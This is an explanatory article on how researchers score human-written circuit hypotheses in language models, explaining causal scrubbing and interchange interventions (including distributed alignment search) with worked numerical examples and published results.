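# How much model behaviour human-written circuit hypotheses explain

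## What does it mean to explain a model's behaviour with a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Training sets the network's millions or billions of parameters, and researchers try to work out what procedure those parameters implement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into components, forming a hypothesis about what each component does, and testing the hypothesis.

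A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour, usually a single narrow one. A *circuit hypothesis* is a human-written claim about which components matter and what each computes. Researchers can test the hypothesis by scrambling everything it leaves out and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the small model studied in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the surname "Dursley" is three tokens: "D", "urs" and "ley". Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, for how likely that token is to come next. An operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the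 power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

This example uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens, and invented logits.

| Possible next token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 | 148.4 | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| the | 3 | 20.1 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
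| John | 2 | 7.4 | 0.042 | 3.17 |

The last column is the *next-token loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over many examples.

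A second measure, the *logit difference*, is the correct token's score minus that of a specific wrong token. For Mary and John, it is 5 − 2 = 3, which means Mary is e³, or about 20, times as probable as John.

### A running sum, and the heads that add to it

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be a few hundred long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. At each position in the text, it keeps a running sum that starts as the token's vector. Each component computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the sum into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing itself, but carries the output of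 every component to the later ones.

The components are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads, arranged in alternating layers. MLPs transform the sum at each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small, for example, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each.

An attention head does two separable jobs. The first is to determine which positions to copy from. The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by one learned matrix to get a *query* and by another to get a *key*. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at another position gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The second job is to determine what to copy. The head multiplies the stream at each position by a third matrix to get a *value*,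 averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an *output* matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the head adds W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j to the stream at position i, where x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j.

Elhage and colleagues found a class of errors in one-layer models that follows directly from this separation between where a head attends and what it copies. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It gives "keep" a large weight from both "in" and "at", and what it copies from "keep" favours both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" is the same whether the current word is "in" or "at". A picture of the attention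 pattern would show the weights but not what the head copies.

Because every component adds to the same sum, the logits also split into a sum. In a one-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs, one part of Mary's logit comes straight from the token vector to the unembedding, and each head contributes another part. With two layers, some contributions pass through a head in the first layer and then a head in the second. Each route from input to output is a *path*. For these attention-only models, the split is exact if we hold the attention patterns fixed and ignore a rescaling step (layer normalisation). MLPs cannot be split as cleanly, and Elhage and colleagues call their limited progress on them a major weakness of the work.

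### Naming the parts and saying what they do

One can draw all this as a *computational graph*, a diagram whose nodes are computations and whose edges show which outputs feed which inputs. Anything a head adds stays in the running sum, so the graph has edges between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. The researcher chooses how large a part of the model each node represents. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 nodes in the models they study if each node is a head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each node is a single MLP neuron.

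*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers mostly find circuits by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output with something else and measuring how much the behaviour degrades. Three kinds of replacement are common.

- *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero.
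- *Mean ablation* puts in the component's average output over a dataset. This removes whatever varies from one input to the next and keeps what is constant; in an example from Wang and colleagues, it removes which name a head outputs but keeps the fact that the head outputs a name.
- *Resampling ablation* puts in the output that the component gives on another randomly chosen input. Causal scrubbing, one of the two main tests of circuit hypotheses, relies on this kind.

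Suppose a component outputs 2, 4 and 9 on three inputs, and the model is running on the first. Zero ablation replaces the 2 with 0, mean ablation with 5, and resampling ablation with 4 or 9. Real outputs are vectors, but the arithmetic is the same. The replacement can also apply to a single edge, so that one later component receives the substitute while the rest receive the original.

This kind of ablation yields a list of parts, which software can now produce. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran their algorithm on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a two-digit number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of the graph's 32,000 edges, all of which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found by hand. The list of edges does not show what the components do. Hanna and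 colleagues had worked out that some early components respond to the "17" and later ones raise the logits of years greater than 17. Conmy and colleagues treat this interpretation as a separate stage after finding the subgraph, and their method does not automate it.

The second stage is to identify the algorithm. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "algorithm" to mean, more or less, a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise. Much of the field stops short of this demanding standard. According to *S^3martCirc* (2026), most newer methods that search for circuits by optimisation still model only which components matter, not how they contribute.

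A list of parts can also be less informative than it looks. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. For each task, they compared the damage from zero-ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and one of their two search methods, the difference in lost accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything. Circuits made of single neurons did distinguish the tasks, but few of those neurons recurred across examples of the same task. So even if a subgraph passes the usual check, that removing it hurts performance, we may learn little from it about how the model does the task. A hypothesis about what each part computes makes stronger claims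 and can be tested more stringently.

### Three cases

Three behaviours have received this fuller treatment, each with a short algorithm that people wrote down and matched to components.

The first is a small transformer that labels strings of parentheses as balanced, such as "(())", or unbalanced, such as ")(". Researchers at Redwood Research hypothesised that particular attention heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and that the nesting depth never falls below zero.

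The second is induction, which means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "ley" followed "urs" earlier, the model raises the probability of "ley" when "urs" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard account, in which two heads produce this behaviour. One head copies information about each token to the position after it. The other, the *induction head*, uses that information to find the token that followed last time and copies it to the output.

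The third case is indirect object identification, as in the Mary and John sentence, where the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does this. Their algorithm finds all the names so far, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains.

### Why researchers wanted numbers

Before 2022, readers of such an account had little way to judge how much it left out. Much of the evidence was visual. After transformers appeared in 2017, researchers published many pictures of attention patterns, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount the dispute that followed in 2019 over whether attention was enough to explain what goes on inside a model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued more broadly that a striking picture makes people feel they understand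 a network whether or not it depicts the network faithfully, and that inspection by eye invites cherry-picking.

Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that several methods produced nearly the same map even after all the model's parameters were reset to random values, so those maps depended little on what the model had learned.

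Ablations were better evidence, since they intervene on the model itself, but researchers chose them case by case. Typically they removed a part that was supposed to matter under the explanation and confirmed that performance fell, or removed a part that wasn't supposed to matter and confirmed that performance held. A fall in performance shows that the part contributes something, but not that it performs the computation described in the explanation, or how much the parts left out of the explanation contribute. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, notes in a footnote that ablations generally suit claims about which components matter, not claims about what information each one processes.

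The work on induction heads shows how much careful research could establish with these methods. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training, ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and gave six arguments that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They graded the strength of their evidence in a table, from "strong, causal" for small attention-only models down to "medium, correlational" for large ones. The grades reflect how confident to be that the heads account for most of this ability. The table gives no figure for how much of the behaviour the two-head algorithm reproduces, so a reader could not have told from it whether the remainder was a twentieth or a third.

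Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, argued that judging a result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the phenomenon, followed by the researcher's own judgement, and that this would not scale to larger models or larger teams. The aim was an equivalent of property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks that code has the properties its author asserts. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later described the core contribution as a single number for the whole explanation.

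## How does causal scrubbing turn an explanation into a number?

Redwood Research scored a whole explanation by treating it as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. An activation is a component's output on a particular input. If two inputs are the same in every way that matters to a component, its activation on one should work just as well on the other. Causal scrubbing randomly makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows and measures how much worse the model performs.

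### Two graphs and a correspondence

A program can turn a hypothesis into a number only if the hypothesis is precise. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis has three parts: a graph G of the model's computation, a graph I of the algorithm that the researchers think the model carries out, and a correspondence c that matches each node of I to a node of G.

The behaviour must be something that can be averaged over a dataset, usually the loss. G therefore takes an input with its correct label, runs the model, and compares the prediction with the label. Researchers can choose how finely to divide G, but it must give the same result as the original computation on every input in the dataset. Wherever I has an edge, G must have one between the matching nodes. If a node of G has no match in I, the hypothesis is that the node doesn't matter.

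Redwood Research introduced the method with an imaginary model that reads three numbers and predicts a label, true or false. Components A, B and C each read the numbers, and D combines their outputs into the prediction. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D takes the OR of the two checks, which is true if at least one passes. Under this hypothesis, the third number and C don't matter.

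This leaves open how A encodes its answer, because c records only which nodes correspond, not how to translate between their values. A might output 0.9 for yes and −2 for no, or a vector of several hundred numbers. Causal scrubbing tests whether A treats inputs alike whenever the check in I gives the same result. The OR rule may also disagree with the correct label on some inputs, in which case the hypothesis implies that the model gets them wrong.

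### One run of the algorithm

The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. One is between equivalent inputs. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's output on the second input can replace its output on the first. D's output can be swapped too, because the OR is true for both inputs. B's output can't, because the second number exceeds 3 only in (5, 6, 7).

The other kind replaces unimportant inputs. C's output can come from any input in the dataset. A's second and third numbers can too, since only the first is supposed to affect A.

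The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making a fresh random choice wherever the hypothesis leaves one open. A run might go like this:

1. The algorithm draws a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true".
2. The loss depends on D. The OR is true on the reference input, so the algorithm draws another input on which it is true, say (8, 0, 4), and computes D from that. The label stays "true".
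3. D depends on A, B and C. On (8, 0, 4), the first check passes and the second fails. For A, the algorithm draws an input whose first number is above 3, say (9, 1, 2). For B, it draws one whose second number is 3 or less, say (2, 3, 6). For C, it draws any input at all, say (1, 2, 9).
4. A keeps its 9 but takes the other two numbers from another random input, (6, 4, 8). B keeps its 3 and takes the rest from (0, 8, 1).
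5. The algorithm runs the components on these inputs, passes the results to D, and computes the loss of D's prediction against the label.

| Component | Runs on | What the hypothesis required |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 4, 8) | First number above 3 |
| B | (0, 3, 1) | Second number 3 or less |
| C | (1, 2, 9) | Nothing |

Only the reference input's label and the fact that the OR is true carry over. If the hypothesis is right, that should be enough for D to predict as well as usual. The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the losses to get the scrubbed loss.

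Now suppose the hypothesis is wrong, and A actually checks whether the first two numbers add up to more than 8. The algorithm will sometimes give A a pair such as 4 and 1, because 4 is greater than 3. A's check then fails, so D may predict "false" for an input labelled "true", and the scrubbed loss goes up.

In step 4, A's second and third numbers came from the same random input because causal scrubbing uses one random input for all of a node's unimportant inputs. If it sampled them separately, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, for instance on whether a layer of twelve heads appeared as one node or as twelve. Researchers who think that even the relationship between two unimportant inputs is irrelevant can sample them separately. Redwood Research counts that as a more specific hypothesis because it permits more swaps.

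Many tests of circuits replace everything outside the circuit but nothing inside it. In this example, such a test would check the claim that C is irrelevant but not the claim about what A computes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that causal scrubbing replaces activations both inside and outside the circuit, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) says that it intervenes on every connection in the network.

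### Unfolding the model into a tree

A model normally processes one input at a time, but A, B and C each needed a different input in the same run. Redwood Research pictures this by unfolding G into a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. Swapping an activation is then the same as swapping all the inputs on the branch that leads to it. The algorithm follows the paths one by one without ever building the tree.

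The tree lets researchers test claims about particular routes through the model. A researcher might think that an early head's output matters to one later head but not to another, although both read it from the residual stream. With a single copy of the early head, any swap would affect both later heads. The tree gives each later head its own copy of the early head, so the algorithm can keep the relevant information in one copy while scrambling the other.

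Making all the swaps at once matters because models often have backups. Suppose three components compute the same thing and the output follows the majority. Replacing any one of them changes nothing, so testing them separately would make all three look unimportant. If a hypothesis leaves out all three, causal scrubbing replaces them together and the behaviour breaks down. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris guessed that no simpler procedure could have produced a single score, because that seemed to require applying every intervention at once. But a low score doesn't show which claim is wrong, so in practice researchers start with a broad hypothesis, make it more specific in stages, and watch where the score falls.

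Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Redwood Research proved that causal scrubbing chooses the inputs to the tree from the distribution with the highest possible entropy, subject to one constraint. At every node of the unfolded graph I, each combination of incoming values must occur as often as it does in ordinary data. In the example, the cases in which both checks pass, only one passes, or neither does keep their usual frequencies. But if large first numbers usually came with large third numbers in the dataset, that relationship would disappear, because the hypothesis doesn't include it.

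### Why resample instead of deleting?

Both kinds of swap are resampling ablations, meaning that the replacement is always something the component outputs on a real input. Redwood Research preferred this to zero and mean ablation because researchers who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its output contains no information about the current input that helps with the task. They rarely mean that the model ignores the output altogether, which they could test by replacing it with an enormous number, and almost any model would fail that test. Later components may still depend on the output having a normal size and spread. An output from another random input has all the usual properties except a connection to the right answer.

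Zero and mean ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. If a component outputs either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, and training has not shaped how later components respond to 0. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that predicts a quantity and happens to predict larger values when one component is set to its mean. Mean ablation of this component would seem to hurt performance on data where the model's predictions are usually too high and help where they are usually too low, even though the component may carry no relevant information.

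Another example shows how an important component can look useless. Developers trained a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The model normally uses M1 and M2. When M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout. The model switches to M3 and performance holds up, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on a different input. M2 still seems to be on, so the model keeps using it, and performance drops because the information belongs to the wrong input. Redwood's researchers admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

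*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained so that most of their weights are zero, uses mean ablation instead of resampling. The researchers grant that this is a strictly weaker test, and in their early experiments the resampling requirement was much harder to meet. But they argue that the unnatural values mean ablation introduces matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant components, and that such values should then hurt performance far more often than they help. Mean ablation would therefore seldom make an explanation look better than it is. The researchers also ablated the circuits themselves and confirmed that performance collapsed.

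That is a reasonable defence in most cases, but the dropout example could pass both checks. Someone who wrongly believed that the circuit consisted of M1 and M3 would find that the model did well with M2 set to its mean. If M1 is essential, they would also find that the model did badly without M1 and M3.

### Rewriting the model before testing it

A component's output rarely matches one step of a human-written algorithm exactly, so researchers can rewrite G in an equivalent form with more convenient nodes. Redwood Research lists several such algebraic rewrites. If two later components use the same output for different purposes, researchers can give each its own copy. If they think a feature occupies only certain directions in an output vector, they can split the vector into the part along those directions and the remainder.

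They can also split an output into a prediction and an error. Suppose a researcher thinks that an MLP computes some simple function f. Whatever f is, the following equation holds, because f cancels out:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

The hypothesis is then that the error in brackets doesn't matter. If f predicts 7.0 and the MLP outputs 7.4, the error is 0.4. Causal scrubbing might replace it with the error from another input, say −0.2, so that the later components receive 6.8. If f describes the MLP well, the errors are small or irrelevant and the loss barely changes. If f describes it badly, the errors contain information the model uses, and swapping them raises the loss. This is especially useful for quantities, such as the proportion of parentheses that are open, where a yes-or-no check would be too crude.

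The same approach works for a neuron that represents more than one feature. In Redwood Research's example, a model uses a single neuron to represent two variables. Its output can be rewritten as a separate term for each variable plus a term for the interference between them, which the explanation treats as unexplained noise. Scrubbing gives each example the interference from some other example, which changes the individual errors but leaves the average loss about the same. If the model compensated for the interference on particular inputs, the explanation would have to include that compensation to reproduce the loss.

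Rewriting gives researchers a lot of freedom, and some rewrites are useless. For example, a lookup table of a model's outputs is equivalent to the model on every input in the dataset but explains nothing about how the model works. Causal scrubbing doesn't rule out such rewrites. Chan and colleagues wrote that allowing them is one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach, although it seems innocuous.

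### From the scrubbed loss to a percentage

A scrubbed loss of 0.5 nats could be excellent for one task and terrible for another. Redwood Research therefore puts it on a scale between the loss of the intact model and that of a damaged baseline:

percentage of loss recovered = 100% × [1 − (scrubbed loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)]

For the baseline, they shuffle the labels at random, so that the model's prediction for one input meets the label of another. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.10 and the baseline a loss of 2.10. The gap is 2.00, and the formula gives these results:

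| Scrubbed loss | Change from the intact model | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −0.04 | 102% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 2.10 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 2.50 | 2.40 | −20% |

A score can exceed 100% if the swaps improve the model's performance, for instance by disrupting a component that was making its predictions worse. The score is negative if the swaps reduce performance more than shuffling the labels does.

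Shuffling is a natural zero point because it corresponds to the emptiest possible hypothesis, that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. The shuffled model is as confident as before but often wrong, so its loss is higher than it would be if it simply gave each label a probability equal to its frequency. A different baseline would turn the same scrubbed loss into a different percentage. Redwood Research cautions that the percentage is mainly an aid to comparing losses and is not very meaningful as a fraction, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the explanation covers four fifths of the mechanism.

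The score also compares average losses, so a scrubbed model could match the original while making different predictions on individual inputs. The researchers considered comparing the full range of outputs, but that would also require explaining the model's noise. Even a network with random parameters, which does nothing interesting, produces particular outputs that would need explaining. According to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the scrubbed loss should ideally track how accurate a hypothesis is, but it doesn't always.

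### Limits on what it can test

The algorithm swaps two activations only if their inputs give exactly the same value at the matching node of I. If a component tracks the proportion of open parentheses, inputs with proportions of 0.50 and 0.51 should be nearly interchangeable, but the algorithm won't swap them. Redwood Research acknowledges an inconsistency, since researchers require exact matches for swaps but accept hypotheses that only partly preserve performance. Redwood tried a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, but this left conceptual problems unsolved, including how best to combine two hypotheses into one.

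The dataset must also contain other inputs that match the pattern the hypothesis treats as important, so that the algorithm can swap in their activations. In a large collection of web text, there is probably only one passage with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. If a hypothesis treats that whole pattern as important, the algorithm finds no other match and leaves the activation unchanged. A very detailed claim can therefore go untested unless researchers can generate new inputs that fit the pattern. Correlated features are also a problem. If two features always occur together in the data, a hypothesis about either one allows the same swaps, and the test cannot show which of them the component detects.

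Causal scrubbing can also take too much computation to be practical. The algorithm follows every path between important nodes separately, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths through the twelve layers, even before counting positions in the text. A hypothesis that names only a few components has far fewer paths to follow, since one ordinary run of the model is enough for all the unimportant inputs to a node. Even so, Conmy and colleagues judged causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses. Their own edge-finding algorithm uses causal scrubbing's criterion but tests much simpler hypotheses, so each test is quick.

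## How do interchange interventions test the same kind of claim?

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the model's performance unchanged. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues developed a test called the interchange intervention, in which swaps can also change the model's answer and the hypothesis has to predict the new one.

Interchange interventions are based on causal abstraction, a theory that treats the network and the human-written algorithm as two descriptions of the same process, one detailed and one simple. The simple description is accurate if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Researchers run the algorithm on the base, but set one variable to the value it takes on the source. They then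 run the network on the base, replacing the matching activation with its value on the source, and check whether the two outputs agree.

### Adding three numbers

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. On the base input [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set S to 9, its value on the source input, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14.

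Now take two invented networks, each with two hidden neurons. The hypothesis is that neuron 1 holds S.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (x + y) / 2 | x |
| Neuron 2 | z | y + z |
| Output | 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 | neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
| Base [1, 3, 5] | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Source [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| Base, with neuron 1 from the source | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

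Both networks always add correctly, so we can't tell from their ordinary outputs which of them computes x + y first. After the swap, only network A outputs 14. It stores half the sum, not the sum itself, but the encoding doesn't matter, as in causal scrubbing.

One match could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

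Researchers can try every swap on very small tasks, but for language models they have to sample. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network that receives four shapes and outputs true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. That gives 6,561 pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations when both variables change, each with its own source. The researchers had set the network's weights by hand to carry out the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's every time.

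As in causal scrubbing, researchers need to make some of the swaps together. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives an example in which five components all check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the majority decides. Under a false hypothesis, two components check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is "true" if at least four checks pass. Swapping a single component never exposes the mistake, because one swap can't change the output of either the network or the false algorithm. But if the base input is 3 and the first two components get their activations from 7, the false algorithm counts four passes and outputs "true", while the real network counts two and outputs "false". Early versions of the method changed only one variable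 at a time, so they would have accepted this hypothesis.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and a single neuron may contribute to several variables. Copying whole neurons would then miss part of the variable or also copy parts of others. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches for the directions in activation space that encode the variable.

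Suppose two neurons represent S by their total. Their values are (3, 1) on the base, which total 4, and (2, 7) on the source, which total 9. Copying the first neuron from the source gives (2, 1), which totals 3, and copying the second gives (3, 7), which totals 10. Neither matches the source's total of 9, but we can also describe the pair by its total and its difference. If we replace the base's total with 9 and keep its difference of 2, we get (5.5, 3.5). This transfers S without changing whatever the difference represents.

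Switching to totals and differences rotates the axes by 45 degrees, apart from a scale factor. DAS learns a rotation of this kind for vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries. It starts with a random rotation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to make the output the algorithm predicts more probable, while keeping the network's parameters fixed. Researchers then measure the accuracy on pairs of inputs not used to learn the rotation.

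Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told the model to say yes if a price lay between two limits and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

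| Hypothesis | Variable that the researchers looked for | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

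For example, suppose the base input has a price of 5.00 and limits of 2.00 and 7.00, so the answer is "yes". The source input has a price of 3.00 and limits of 4.00 and 9.00, so the price is below the lower limit. If we transfer only the result of the lower-limit check from the source to the base, the algorithm predicts that Alpaca will switch to "no".

The boundary hypotheses did clearly better than the other two, and the rotations Wu and colleagues learned also worked in new settings. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 reached an accuracy of 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Another reached 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation vector. The figures in the table are somewhat inflated because each is the best result over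 several layers, many positions in the text and three training runs.

The left-boundary hypothesis scored highest even though it is the least detailed. It has only one intermediate variable and leaves the comparison with the upper limit to the algorithm's final step, without specifying how Alpaca makes that comparison. The test replaces only that variable's value and lets the rest of the network run on the base input as usual. A score of 0.90 therefore means that the model uses the variable in roughly the way the hypothesis describes, not that the hypothesis covers 90% of the computation.

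### Scoring a partly correct algorithm

Few algorithms match a network exactly, so researchers need a way to score how closely one matches. According to *Causal Abstraction*, any such score depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two outcomes, which interventions they sample, and how they combine the results. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each swap 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. Someone who needed an explanation to be reliable on a particular class of inputs could sample only from that class, or report the worst result instead of the average.

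The algorithms for the price task are always right, while Alpaca is wrong 15% of the time, so even a good account of how Alpaca works will usually score below 100%. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the accuracy of the hypothesis with both boundaries fell to 0.71. Wu and colleagues think the model may use the same mechanism on these examples and narrowly miss the right answer. They note that an algorithm could still reach 100% if it also predicted the errors.

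*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by removing every example in which the model gets the base or the source wrong. MIB is a benchmark for interpretability methods, and one of its two tracks measures how well a method can find a given variable of an algorithm inside a language model.

For the indirect object identification task, the benchmark measures the squared difference between the logit that the algorithm predicts after a swap and the network's actual logit, instead of counting matching answers. Lower scores are better. This measure can reveal a swap that moves the logits by the wrong amount even if the top answer is right. For their own baselines, the researchers looked for the variables in the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. The private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes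 it harder for a method to succeed by memorising particular names.

Across the benchmark's tasks, DAS performed best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent activations as a large set of features without being given a hypothesis, did no better than plain neurons. Using the hypothesis to guide the search therefore helps a lot in finding a particular variable, but the search may then fit the hypothesis too well.

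The results for two other tasks show how much the score can vary between hypotheses. For multiple-choice science questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For two-digit addition, the proposed algorithm carries the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, for example, transferring the carry changes it from 1 to 0, and the answer should drop from 42 to 32. These are the accuracies of DAS on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta:

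| Variable | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 88% | 99% |
| Position of the answer | 74% | 84% |
| Carry in addition | 54% | 65% |

Llama got 96% of the addition problems right, and the benchmark excluded the ones it got wrong, so errors on the task don't explain the low score for the carry. The model may add numbers in some other way, or it may represent the carry in a form or place that the search didn't cover. Wu and colleagues point out that, for their own method, a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is missing.

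### How this differs from causal scrubbing

Both tests start from a claim that certain parts of a network correspond to certain variables of an algorithm, and both copy activations from other real inputs.

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | May change the value of a variable | Keep the value of every variable |
| Prediction | The output becomes what the algorithm now gives | Performance stays the same on average |
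| Comparison | With the algorithm's output | Usually with the correct label |
| Parts the hypothesis leaves out | Run on the base input | Run on random inputs |
| Network | In its ordinary form | Unfolded into a tree |
| Score | Proportion of matching outputs | Average loss, rescaled |

In the adding networks, causal scrubbing would test whether neuron 1 holds x + y by copying its activation from an input with the same sum as [1, 3, 5], such as [4, 0, 2]. It would copy neuron 2's activation from an input with the same z, such as [7, 2, 5]. Network A would still output 4 + 5 = 9, but network B would output 4 + 7 = 11. Both tests would therefore show that the hypothesis is false for network B, because the output doesn't change as predicted under the interchange intervention and doesn't stay the same under causal scrubbing.

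Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can give different results when the variables are right but the algorithm's answer is wrong. Suppose the hypothesised algorithm outputs 100 minus the sum. Two inputs have the same value of 100 minus the sum exactly when they have the same sum, so causal scrubbing would permit the same swaps as before, and network A would get a perfect score. Interchange interventions would reject the algorithm on nearly every swap because, for example, it would predict 86 where the network outputs 14. *Causal Abstraction* attributes this difference to the fact that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to swap and never intervenes on it.

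Jenner and colleagues give a more extreme case. Their hypothesis has one node for every node of the network, and each node stores everything it receives. This hypothesis implies that all the information matters everywhere, so causal scrubbing can't make any swaps and the hypothesis passes. An interchange test rejects it, because an algorithm that only stores its input never produces the network's answer.

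In other respects, causal scrubbing can be the stricter test, because it replaces everything the hypothesis leaves out, whereas an interchange intervention leaves those parts working normally. This helps the left-boundary hypothesis about Alpaca pass an interchange test, since whatever handles the upper limit remains intact. Unfolding the network also lets causal scrubbing combine activations from more inputs in a single run, which may expose failures that never occur in an interchange test. An interchange test takes much less compute, though, since it needs little more than one run per input.

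Causal scrubbing is more lenient in that it compares only average losses, whereas interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs case by case. But that accuracy does not measure the network's confidence. A swap that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.51 may still count as a match, although it would raise the loss considerably.

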